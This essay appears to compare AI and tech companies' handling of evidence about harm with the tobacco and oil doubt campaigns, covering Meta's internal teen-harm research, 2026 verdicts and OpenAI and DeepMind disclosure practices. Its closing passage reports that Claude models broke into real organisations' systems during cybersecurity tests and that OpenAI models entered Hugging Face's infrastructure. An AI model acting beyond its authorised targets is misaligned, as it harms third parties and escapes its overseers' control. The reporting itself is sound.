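# How far AI industry influence tactics resemble historical doubt campaigns

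## What a doubt campaign is and how to test for one

A doubt campaign is an organised effort by an industry to avoid regulation or liability by making the science on a harm look unsettled, even though the industry has evidence of that harm. US cigarette makers ran the best-documented one, from the 1950s to the 1990s, and oil companies used similar methods against the science of global warming. Researchers have since looked for the pattern in other industries. *Research Outlines Corporate Strategies that Undermine Public Health* (Mondschein, 2026) reports on a New England Journal of Medicine study that found common strategies across the tobacco, pharmaceutical, fossil fuel, food, chemical and opioid industries.

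AI companies now face the same comparison. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of the state's governor. They used tobacco and oil as warnings about what can happen when an industry keeps the evidence of its own risks to itself, but said they did not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of cigarette and oil companies. The hard part of the comparison is determining whether the motives match or only the methods, which requires a more exact account of the earlier cases than the phrase "tobacco playbook" provides.

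### The cigarette makers and the oil industry

On 14 December 1953 the heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, had organised the meeting in response to research linking smoking to lung cancer. Accounts of the date differ by a day, probably because there were two meetings. Trinity College's *Fake News* reports that the executives first met among themselves and brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day. In a memo of 24 December, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

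The companies also agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by hinting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recounts in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The agreement kept every firm to the same public position, since a company advertising a safer cigarette would have conceded that other cigarettes were dangerous.

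On 4 January 1954, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They maintained that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that the question needed more research. They set up a committee for that research and could steer its grants and publicity. The appeals court calls the companies' stance the "open question" position, and the industry kept to it for more than forty years.

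A call for more research was not absurd in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judgment in the same case, Kessler (2006) found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She still found the companies' 1950s denials false, because the companies had recognised in internal documents the link they were jointly denying. Scientific consensus therefore does not determine whether a company knew of a harm. In this comparison, a known harm is one for which the company had good evidence when it spoke in public.

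The most famous sentence in the tobacco files, "Doubt is our product", dates from 1969. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces it to the marketing staff of one company, Brown & Williamson, and probably to a senior brand marketing supervisor, Robert Pittman, though it is often treated as the confession of a whole industry. The staff proposed printing defensive text inside cigarette advertisements, and the company went on to develop and test such advertisements for its KOOL brand. One of the objectives filed with the proposal is to rid the public of "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer", so the marketers wrote as though they believed smoking did not cause it. The proposal is good evidence of a plan to create a controversy, but poor evidence that the planners knew smoking was harmful, which the courts had to establish from other files.

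In the oil case, the public statement came six months after the private briefing. On 29 February 1980 a task force of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, met at LaGuardia Airport with members from Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio. A consultant, John Laurmann, told them what to expect if carbon dioxide emissions kept growing at 3% a year. The American Petroleum Institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980) record his figures: 1°C of warming by 2005, "barely noticeable"; 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences; and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". In August the API published a policy booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, which Franta (2021) compares with those minutes in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*. In the booklet, the API acknowledged that some scientists expected warming,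 then named the astronomer Carl Sagan among others who were "more sanguine". Sagan and his co-authors had in fact written that cooling from deforestation and spreading deserts would offset only part of the warming. The booklet left out Laurmann's forecast. He had also called the error in climate modelling "very large", so the API did not have the certainty that the cigarette makers came to have, but it had a serious warning and passed on only the comforting part of what it heard. Franta, who discloses work as a consulting expert in climate litigation, shows what the organisation had heard, but not whether the booklet's writers had heard it.

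### Four tactics and what would count as a match

Four tactics recur in these histories: downplaying known harms, paying for friendly research and think tanks, making safety the user's responsibility, and stalling. The New England Journal study sorts much the same conduct into knowledge capture, regulatory and policy capture, and shaping the public narrative. Innocent conduct can resemble any of these tactics, so anyone testing for a doubt campaign has to state in advance what evidence they will accept.

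A company downplays a harm when it has internal evidence that its product causes that harm but publicly denies or minimizes it, at the time or later. The evidence and the statement must both have known dates and concern the same harm. An executive who has read data on teenagers' sleep does not contradict it by being too optimistic about unemployment. Silence is harder to classify. The trial court counted the suppression of research as part of the tobacco fraud, so withholding evidence can qualify, most clearly when the company was addressing the public on the same subject, as the API was. Rejecting a critic's forecast qualifies only if the company's own people had evidence that the critic was right.

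Paying researchers or think tanks is, by itself, weak evidence of a doubt campaign. When second-hand smoke became an issue, cigarette makers created a Center for Indoor Air Research to coordinate and fund their studies with what the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit calls "the appearance of independence". According to the Brazilian health research foundation Fiocruz, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris had consultants in seven Latin American countries by 1993 who were meant to pass for independent experts while they wrote editorials, spoke at conferences and produced studies playing down the risk. A match with these tactics requires money, some hold over what the recipients study or publish, and a tie that the audience cannot easily see. An AI company that openly funds a university laboratory or think tank and leaves it free to publish meets only the first of these conditions.

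In court, the tobacco industry combined denial with shifting responsibility to the user, even though blaming the user concedes that the product carries a risk. The historian Robert Proctor, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), summed up the industry's defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof", which meant that a smoker who fell ill had only himself to blame. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), a history of the industry's tactics, also connects claims of scientific uncertainty with claims of individual responsibility. Low-tar cigarettes could shift responsibility through the product itself, by giving smokers a safety measure to take. The companies promoted them to worried smokers as the healthier choice while knowing that smokers make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often and inhaling more deeply, which brings the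 tar back up.

On that model, a tactic matches only if the company makes users responsible for a risk that its design decisions largely determine and that users cannot realistically control. Telling people to check a chatbot's answers is an ordinary warning. It would match if the company had found that people do not check, could have reduced the errors, and relied on the warning anyway.

The files describe delay more frankly than any other tactic. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade body, told its president that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. The memo, which SourceWatch reproduces, describes this as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". While following this strategy, the companies also lobbied over the wording of rules. Bommasani and colleagues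 recount that the first US regulation, in 1966, required one line on the packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous", and that the companies had pressed for that line instead of anything stronger.

Many people ask for more evidence before a law passes, and many of them are right to. A company's request matches the tobacco pattern when the company will not name the evidence that would satisfy it, already holds such evidence, or opposes the measures that would produce it. A company that asks for further study and hands over its data does not fit the pattern, even if its request delays the rule.

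### Three degrees of resemblance

Even when an AI company's conduct matches one of these tactics, the resemblance may be shallow or deep. The shallowest degree is "same tactic", in which an AI company outwardly does what a cigarette company did, such as funding academics or disputing a study. Anyone can establish this from grant records, lobbying registers and press statements, but it is weak evidence because every lobby uses these methods.

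The next degree is same function, where the conduct has the same effect as a historical doubt campaign. It makes a harm look less settled than it is, or it keeps a rule from being adopted. The evidence lies in timing and results, such as the text of a bill before and after a company objected, or a regulator citing a study the company had paid for. Conduct can reach this degree without bad faith, because staff who sincerely believe their product is safe may still delay a rule that the public needed.

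Same knowledge and intent is the degree that made the tobacco case one of fraud. It requires that the company had evidence of the harm and used the tactic to hide or blur it. A newspaper reader in January 1954 could see cigarette makers disputing studies and promising research, but not what the makers' own scientists had told them or why they had promised the research. Those facts concern what particular people read, wrote and decided, and a company can draft a public statement that reveals none of them.

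Outsiders therefore normally need internal documents, which they normally get through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant papers. The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999. The trial began in 2004, half a century after the Frank Statement, and lasted nine months. It included testimony from 246 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine, light cigarettes, marketing to the young and second-hand smoke, and had suppressed documents and research. The appeals court upheld most of her findings on liability. Even with all this evidence, the government failed to prove one of its charges, that the companies had deliberately chosen not to use feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

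Internal documents also need careful reading. In *INDRA*, a paper on a search tool for such archives, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) estimate that five decades of US litigation have produced hundreds of millions of pages. They warn that some authors wrote with a future lawsuit in mind, a practice they call "eavescasting", so a reassuring memo may have been meant for a judge. Missing documents don't prove innocence either, because the government presented evidence that tobacco employees and lawyers had destroyed papers.

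Evidence of what a company knew can also come from leaks, testimony and, unusually in the case of AI, the company's own publications. Bommasani and colleagues quote a 2025 report in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That report is public evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. It is much harder to infer an intent to conceal from a published warning, though a company could still contradict its own technical report before a legislature. Where neither documents nor disclosures exist, a finding can go no further than "same function", however suspicious the conduct looks.

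### Which companies the comparison covers

"The AI industry" covers at least four kinds of business. Platform companies, such as Meta and Google's YouTube, run services that use recommendation algorithms to select what people see. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, sell the processors that both depend on. Investors, from venture capital firms to large technology companies, own stakes in the other three and fund some of the industry's political activity. These categories overlap, since Meta and Google also build general-purpose models. Evidence about Instagram therefore applies to Meta as a platform company but not, by itself, to Meta's language models.

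These businesses have access to different evidence. A platform company can measure how its service affects users over years. A frontier developer tests a model before release, and some of the gravest harms it looks for have not yet happened to anyone. A chip maker sees orders, and an investor may see little beyond accounts and forecasts. Different laws also threaten them. Platform companies face limits on feeds for teenagers, frontier developers face mandatory safety testing, and chip makers face export controls. A chip maker lobbying against export controls may be acting purely out of self-interest, but it is not concealing harm to users found by its own research.

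Evidence of knowledge and intent applies to a particular company at a particular date. The tobacco court could treat the cigarette makers as one enterprise because they had met, agreed on a public position, and created and staffed joint bodies to promote it. Even so, Kessler treated Liggett separately when deciding remedies, because it had broken with the other companies and admitted that smoking causes cancer. Extending a finding about Meta to OpenAI would require evidence of similar coordination or OpenAI's own documents. Membership of the same trade association supports only the narrower claim that both companies paid for the same lobbying, not a claim about what either knew.

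## Meta's internal research on social media harm and its public statements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the record closest to the tobacco case of any company that builds AI. Its staff studied whether the apps hurt people, its executives spoke publicly about the same question, and outsiders can now compare the two. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large set of internal files to Congress, the press and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them as the "Facebook Files". In November 2025 lawyers for US school districts described a further set, obtained through discovery, in a court filing. The second set needs more caution because, when the filing appeared, the public could read only the lawyers' account of the documents.

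### What Meta's researchers found

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from the Harvard team that archived Haugen's documents, summarises 19 internal studies. For the earliest large study, in July 2018, researchers surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users and matched their answers to a month of their usage data. About 3.1% had serious trouble with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change. Among teenagers and young adults, the share was 4 to 6%.

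The Instagram studies followed in late 2019, and the first results were mixed. Researchers held focus groups in Los Angeles and London and surveyed 2,503 people in Britain. They reported in October that most teenagers thought Instagram was good for their mental health, but that those already unhappy with their lives fared worse on it. Teenagers in a five-country study the same month reported more benefits than drawbacks. A November survey of 22,410 users in six countries produced the finding that made headlines two years later: "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

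Larger surveys had similar results. In a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the US, Britain and India, reported in April 2020, 37% of girls said that other people's Instagram posts often or very often made them feel worse about their body or appearance. In February 2021, researchers who surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries found that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their looks with those of people on Instagram, while 33% of all users did.

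All these figures are based on self-reports. A girl who says Instagram makes her feel worse may well be right, but she might have felt worse without it, and a survey with no comparison group cannot distinguish the two. Meta had a better source of evidence because it could change the product for some users and not for others.

It did this in Project Daisy, a test of hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. For six weeks in November and December 2019, 12% of Instagram's monthly users got the altered version. They cared less about likes and compared their own counts with other people's less often. Researchers later estimated that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% overall. Revenue fell by about 1%, and some users complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular. The research team tentatively recommended a launch but called it "a judgment call".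 Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months after the date the team had proposed, and left it off by default.

The Harvard paper argues that Meta was protecting its revenue while appearing to act. That is a fair reading of the default setting, although a 2% improvement would not have transformed teenagers' lives, and hiding the counts had drawbacks for users. Daisy matters more here as evidence of what Meta knew. By early 2020, the company had experimental results, not just opinions, on how one of its design choices affected how users compared themselves with others.

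### What executives said in 2021

In March 2021, a House committee asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about children and mental health. He answered that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could have mental health benefits. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably quite small. The Wall Street Journal quoted both remarks alongside the leaked surveys it published in September.

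Meta's own research partly supported each remark. Many teenagers had reported benefits, and the effect of Daisy was small. But Zuckerberg left out the finding about girls and their bodies, which his researchers had already reported several times. The omission resembles the one in the American Petroleum Institute's 1980 booklet.

It is harder to establish what Zuckerberg himself had read. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* quotes a former employee who thought that nothing like Daisy, which cost advertising revenue, could pass without Zuckerberg's approval. The paper also cites CNN's reporting that in 2019 he rejected a proposal, backed by Mosseri and other senior executives, to disable beauty filters. So he very likely knew that his staff were worried about social comparison and appearance, but this doesn't prove that he had the survey results in mind when he testified.

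Meta replied to the leak on 26 September 2021 in a post by its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury. She wrote that the "1 in 3" figure covered only girls who had already reported problems with body image. For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the affected girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had made things worse. Her correction means that the famous sentence overstated the finding. It does not apply to the later survey of 36,000 teenagers, and Meta made it only after someone else had published the research.

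Of the three degrees of resemblance, the 2021 record fairly clearly supports "same function", because parents and legislators heard a more reassuring account than the one circulating inside Meta. The Haugen documents alone do not support the stronger claim that the company intended to deceive them.

### Project Mercury

The 2025 filing contains a stronger allegation. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study how deactivating Facebook affects people, in a project code-named Project Mercury. Those who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

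The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing, and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher objected in writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that staying silent would be like the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and then withholding the information. According to the plaintiffs, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

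The tobacco remark is the most quotable line in the filing, but it shows only an employee warning colleagues about how silence would look, not an executive planning to stay silent. The researcher's objection is more useful because it comes from someone close to the data, although the researcher defended only one of the four results, the one on social comparison.

How badly the statement to Congress conflicts with Meta's research depends on which study it is compared with. Mercury studied people who gave up Facebook, while the statement was about teenage girls, many of whom were on Instagram. Meta could argue that a one-week Facebook study quantifies nothing about them. But Meta also had its survey of 36,000 teenagers and the Daisy experiment, which measured effects on teenagers separately. If the plaintiffs report the statement accurately, a candid answer would have been that the company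 had numbers but doubted that they proved causation.

Meta disputes the whole account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told reporters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He said Meta had spent more than a decade listening to parents, researching the issues and making changes to protect teenagers. Meta also asked the court to strike the documents, and Stone said it objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The company calls Mercury a pilot that tried and failed to overcome expectation effects. People who quit Facebook know that they have quit, and if they have spent years reading that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do, regardless of the app's actual effect on their mood.

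This is a serious objection, and the plaintiffs' own account suggests that Meta did not invent it for the lawsuit, since a complaint in 2020 that the "media narrative" had tainted the answers made the same point in less technical language. But a company that believes a pilot has failed would normally redesign the study, and the plaintiffs say Meta did not.

The filing also covers Google, TikTok and Snapchat, in less detail. The plaintiffs allege that TikTok sponsored the National PTA, the American parent-teacher association, and that TikTok officials then boasted internally that the group would "do whatever we want". Mercury does not show what those companies knew about their own users.

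### What other deactivation experiments show

Independent economists have run larger versions of the same experiment. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users. Roughly 1,700 of them were willing to give the site up for a modest payment, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these to stay off it for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Well-being in that group rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the rest, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

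Before the 2020 election, another team led by Allcott ran a much larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, published in 2025 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Some users stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group returned after one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

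Two teams that published far more detail about their experiments also found that people feel somewhat better away from Facebook, so the direction of Mercury's result was not a fluke. But these experiments cannot resolve Meta's objection, because their participants also knew they had given up Facebook, and a larger sample does not remove an expectation that all participants share.

A study that didn't require anyone to quit provides better evidence on that point. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared surveys of students' mental health before and after it arrived at each campus. The paper found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations and attributed this to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Expectations are unlikely to explain the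 result, because the students were answering a general health survey at a time when few people thought Facebook was harmful. The result supports the Meta researcher who defended the finding on social comparison. However, the Facebook of 2005 had no like button and no algorithm choosing most of what people saw, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much harm the current product does.

The 2020 experiment also complicates the charge that Meta buried evidence. It was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, and Meta employees were among the authors. The company was helping outsiders test nearly the same question, with a commitment to publish, in the same year that it allegedly dropped Mercury. A cigarette maker in the 1950s would not have taken part in such a study, although the results on mood did not appear until 2025.

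Researchers still disagree about whether social media causes poor mental health, for reasons that go beyond Meta's reply. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* cites teams at Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, the UK Medical Research Council and Stanford who found little evidence of a link. The deactivation experiments enrolled adults, but the debate is mostly about 13- to 17-year-olds. They also measured what happens when one person leaves for a few weeks. A girl who deletes Instagram while her classmates stay on it may simply miss out, so her experience is little guide to what would happen in a school where nobody has it. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. In an exploratory analysis of the 2020 data, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect.

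The tobacco companies denied one of the strongest associations in medicine, whereas Meta's statements concern an average effect that independent researchers put at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, with a real possibility of severe harm to a minority. It is therefore more plausible that Meta's executives believed their public statements. This does not excuse omitting the internal findings, since in 2023 the US Surgeon General was still asking technology companies for data to fill gaps in the public evidence.

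### What the courts decided in 2026

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026, one in New Mexico on the 24th and one in Los Angeles on the 25th. The two juries decided different questions.

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

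Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a danger it never noticed. The jurors also found grounds for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud, but they did not have to decide whether Meta had hidden research. Their finding on cause applies to a single person, and "substantial factor" leaves room for other causes. Meta's public response has focused on those other causes. A spokesperson called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said that nobody could link it to a single app. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

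Thousands of similar claims are pending, and the next cases have not shown a pattern. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. Jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began in Los Angeles on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. The two plaintiffs had sued in 2023.

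New Mexico's child-safety case bears much more directly on concealment. The state argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the jury agreed and found thousands of violations of state law, which carried a $375 million penalty. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. Of all the 2026 outcomes on young people, this one most closely matches the definition of a doubt campaign, because the jurors had to consider what the company knew as well as what its products did. Meta has said it will appeal.

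The judge ordered the further $567 million in August, in a second phase of the same case. The money pays for measures to address the harm to young people and is not a penalty for additional violations. The judge also required warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, had begun a trial in federal court in Oakland, where Mosseri had started to testify and the lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg. On 26 August the attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) adds that the agreement also covers the District of Columbia and some US territories,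 and other reports put the maximum at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on daily use by children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on features such as like counts. The limits on like counts come close to Daisy, the plan to hide likes that Instagram had made optional five years earlier.

Virginia's attorney general said when announcing the deal that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public". The states had made the same accusation, but the settlement ended the trial before a jury could rule on it. The $17 billion payment, about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue, suggests that the company saw a serious risk of losing. It may also have wanted to keep its chief executive off the witness stand and avoid years of further trials, and companies sometimes pay to end cases they think they could win. The settlement adds almost nothing to the documents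 as evidence of what Meta knew, and it may have kept some evidence from coming out by stopping the trial in its second week.

The largest penalty of the year came from a case about Facebook's statements on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, not teenagers' mental health. New Mexico sued in 2021, after the discovery that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of users. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. The jury multiplied them by the number of people in the state who might have seen them to get more than 43 million violations. Judge Francis Mathew could have imposed $5,000 for each, or about $219 billion. On 21 October he ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

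His reasoning bears directly on what Facebook knew. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) summarises the ruling: Facebook went on making promises about privacy after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about two apps out of thousands. Mathew quoted an email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". The court thus found what the Haugen documents only suggest, that executives kept making public statements that contradicted internal warnings from staff. However, the harm was a loss of privacy, and the dispute was over what Facebook did with data rather than over scientific evidence, so the case involved deception but not a doubt campaign.

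Meta's appeal is more likely to reduce the penalty than to overturn the finding against it. Its lawyers argue that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that the penalty exceeds constitutional limits on fines. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) notes another objection, that the count includes residents who did not use Facebook. Legal experts who spoke to Knauth and Novak Jones thought the counting method was the weakest part of the judgment. Meta's chief legal officer said in October that the company was confident of winning on appeal. The state's attorney general expects the appeal to take three or four years, with interest running at 15% a year.

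### How much of this concerns AI

Two of the leaked findings describe harm through recommendation algorithms, which are AI systems that predict what each user will respond to and show more of it. Meta's staff noted that people who looked for content about eating disorders on Instagram got more of it over time. In March 2021 researchers reported that the topics most likely to make viewers feel worse about their bodies, such as fashion and beauty, made up a quarter of what people saw on Instagram and a third of what teenage girls saw. Teenage girls saw five posts from the most popular accounts for every post from a friend.

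Other parts of the record don't involve AI. Like counts and infinite scroll don't require machine learning, and the privacy judgment concerned the data Facebook let outside companies take. Citing the 2026 verdicts as rulings on AI overstates their scope.

Meta also offers chatbots, which are linked to its social media record by the company rather than the technology. The same chief executive runs both businesses, and the New Mexico judge's August order restricts Meta's AI chatbots as well as its feeds. Meta's internal rules on how those chatbots may talk to children have also raised questions. The social media record is a good reason to ask what Meta's staff have measured about teenagers who confide in a chatbot, and to compare the dates with what its executives have said, but that record doesn't show what the answer is.

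## What AI developers disclose and withhold about harm from their products

Meta's rules for its chatbots, like its Instagram research, became public through an internal document that the company had not chosen to release. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the rules, which covered Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to generate false medical information, and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them.

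The document is evidence of Meta's policy, but it doesn't show how many children had such conversations or what came of them. Nobody outside Meta can count the conversations without the company's logs. But Meta needed no study to know what its own rules allowed, and Senator Edward Markey had already raised general concerns about the chatbots in a letter to Zuckerberg in September 2023. After the Reuters story, Markey complained that Meta had still not addressed serious questions about their effect on young people's mental health. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, objected that the company had retracted the rules only after they became public.

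Meta's silence about a permissive rule is weak evidence of a doubt campaign, because it did not make any science look unsettled. But Meta did leave it to a reporter to disclose a rule that parents would have wanted to know about. Other chatbot makers have behaved differently, at least sometimes.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI itself published some of its most uncomfortable figures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post of 27 October 2025, it estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000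 and 1.2 million people.

These figures estimate how many ChatGPT users are in distress, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would have been suicidal anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them. Measuring the chatbot's effect would require a comparison group, which Meta's surveys of teenage girls also lacked. Only the attachment figure measures something ChatGPT must have contributed to.

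OpenAI chose the categories, the cut-offs and when to publish the figures. It announced them together with a model update that it estimated had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80%. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because the conversations are private. An estimate for a single week also cannot show a trend, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter the numbers substantially.

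OpenAI had been studying emotional use of ChatGPT since at least March 2025, when it published research on the subject with the MIT Media Lab. In that research, the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. By October, a family was suing OpenAI over a teenager's death, which gave the company a legal reason to show that it was paying attention.

OpenAI came closest to downplaying the problem on 14 October, when Altman wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. If he had already seen the estimates, he left out how many people they covered. But he did not claim to have ended the problem, the company had test results that pointed to an improvement, and it published the estimates 13 days later.

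### Research that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly held back

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about AI's effect on jobs, if its former staff are right. Gizmodo, summarising a report by WIRED, wrote that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. He later joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

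eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* recalls an earlier complaint by Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI. When he left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. The company disbanded his team, according to Fortune (2024), and moved its economic research group elsewhere. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI now preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

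Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes from two OpenAI responses, a statement and an internal memo. In the statement, the company said the team "conducts rigorous analysis" and that its work covers disruption as well as benefits. The memo's author did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but argued that OpenAI is "not just a research institution" and that people expect it to take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions".

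A rule that findings should arrive with solutions is reasonable for a software flaw, which a company can fix before announcing. OpenAI cannot fix unemployment, so the same rule could postpone its worst findings about jobs indefinitely. It is unclear whether this has happened. OpenAI's managers decide what the team publishes, and outsiders who can't see the unpublished work can't tell a suppressed finding from a weak draft or know how long the company has had it. The secrecy also matters less than it did with cigarettes, because economists can measure employment from public statistics, though OpenAI has the advantage of data on what people use ChatGPT for.

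Current and former researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the Google research that today's language models are built on. Most of this is ordinary protection of trade secrets.

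According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Wanting to look good would not explain withholding the work on OpenAI's models. These accounts do not describe DeepMind suppressing evidence that a product had hurt anyone, and a poor benchmark score is not a harm. Still, managers who can stop a paper because it embarrasses the company could stop a safety paper for the same reason.

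Google was also late with safety information it had promised. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of the safety testing, so for a while people were using the model without being able to read its test results. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Nolan (2025) covered the accusation as a dispute over a delayed report. Google alone decided when the results would appear, and it presumably had at least some of them at launch.

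### Accidents with Claude

Anthropic published three accounts in 2026 of its Claude models taking actions nobody had asked for on real computer systems. In July it disclosed that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI admitted that its own models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

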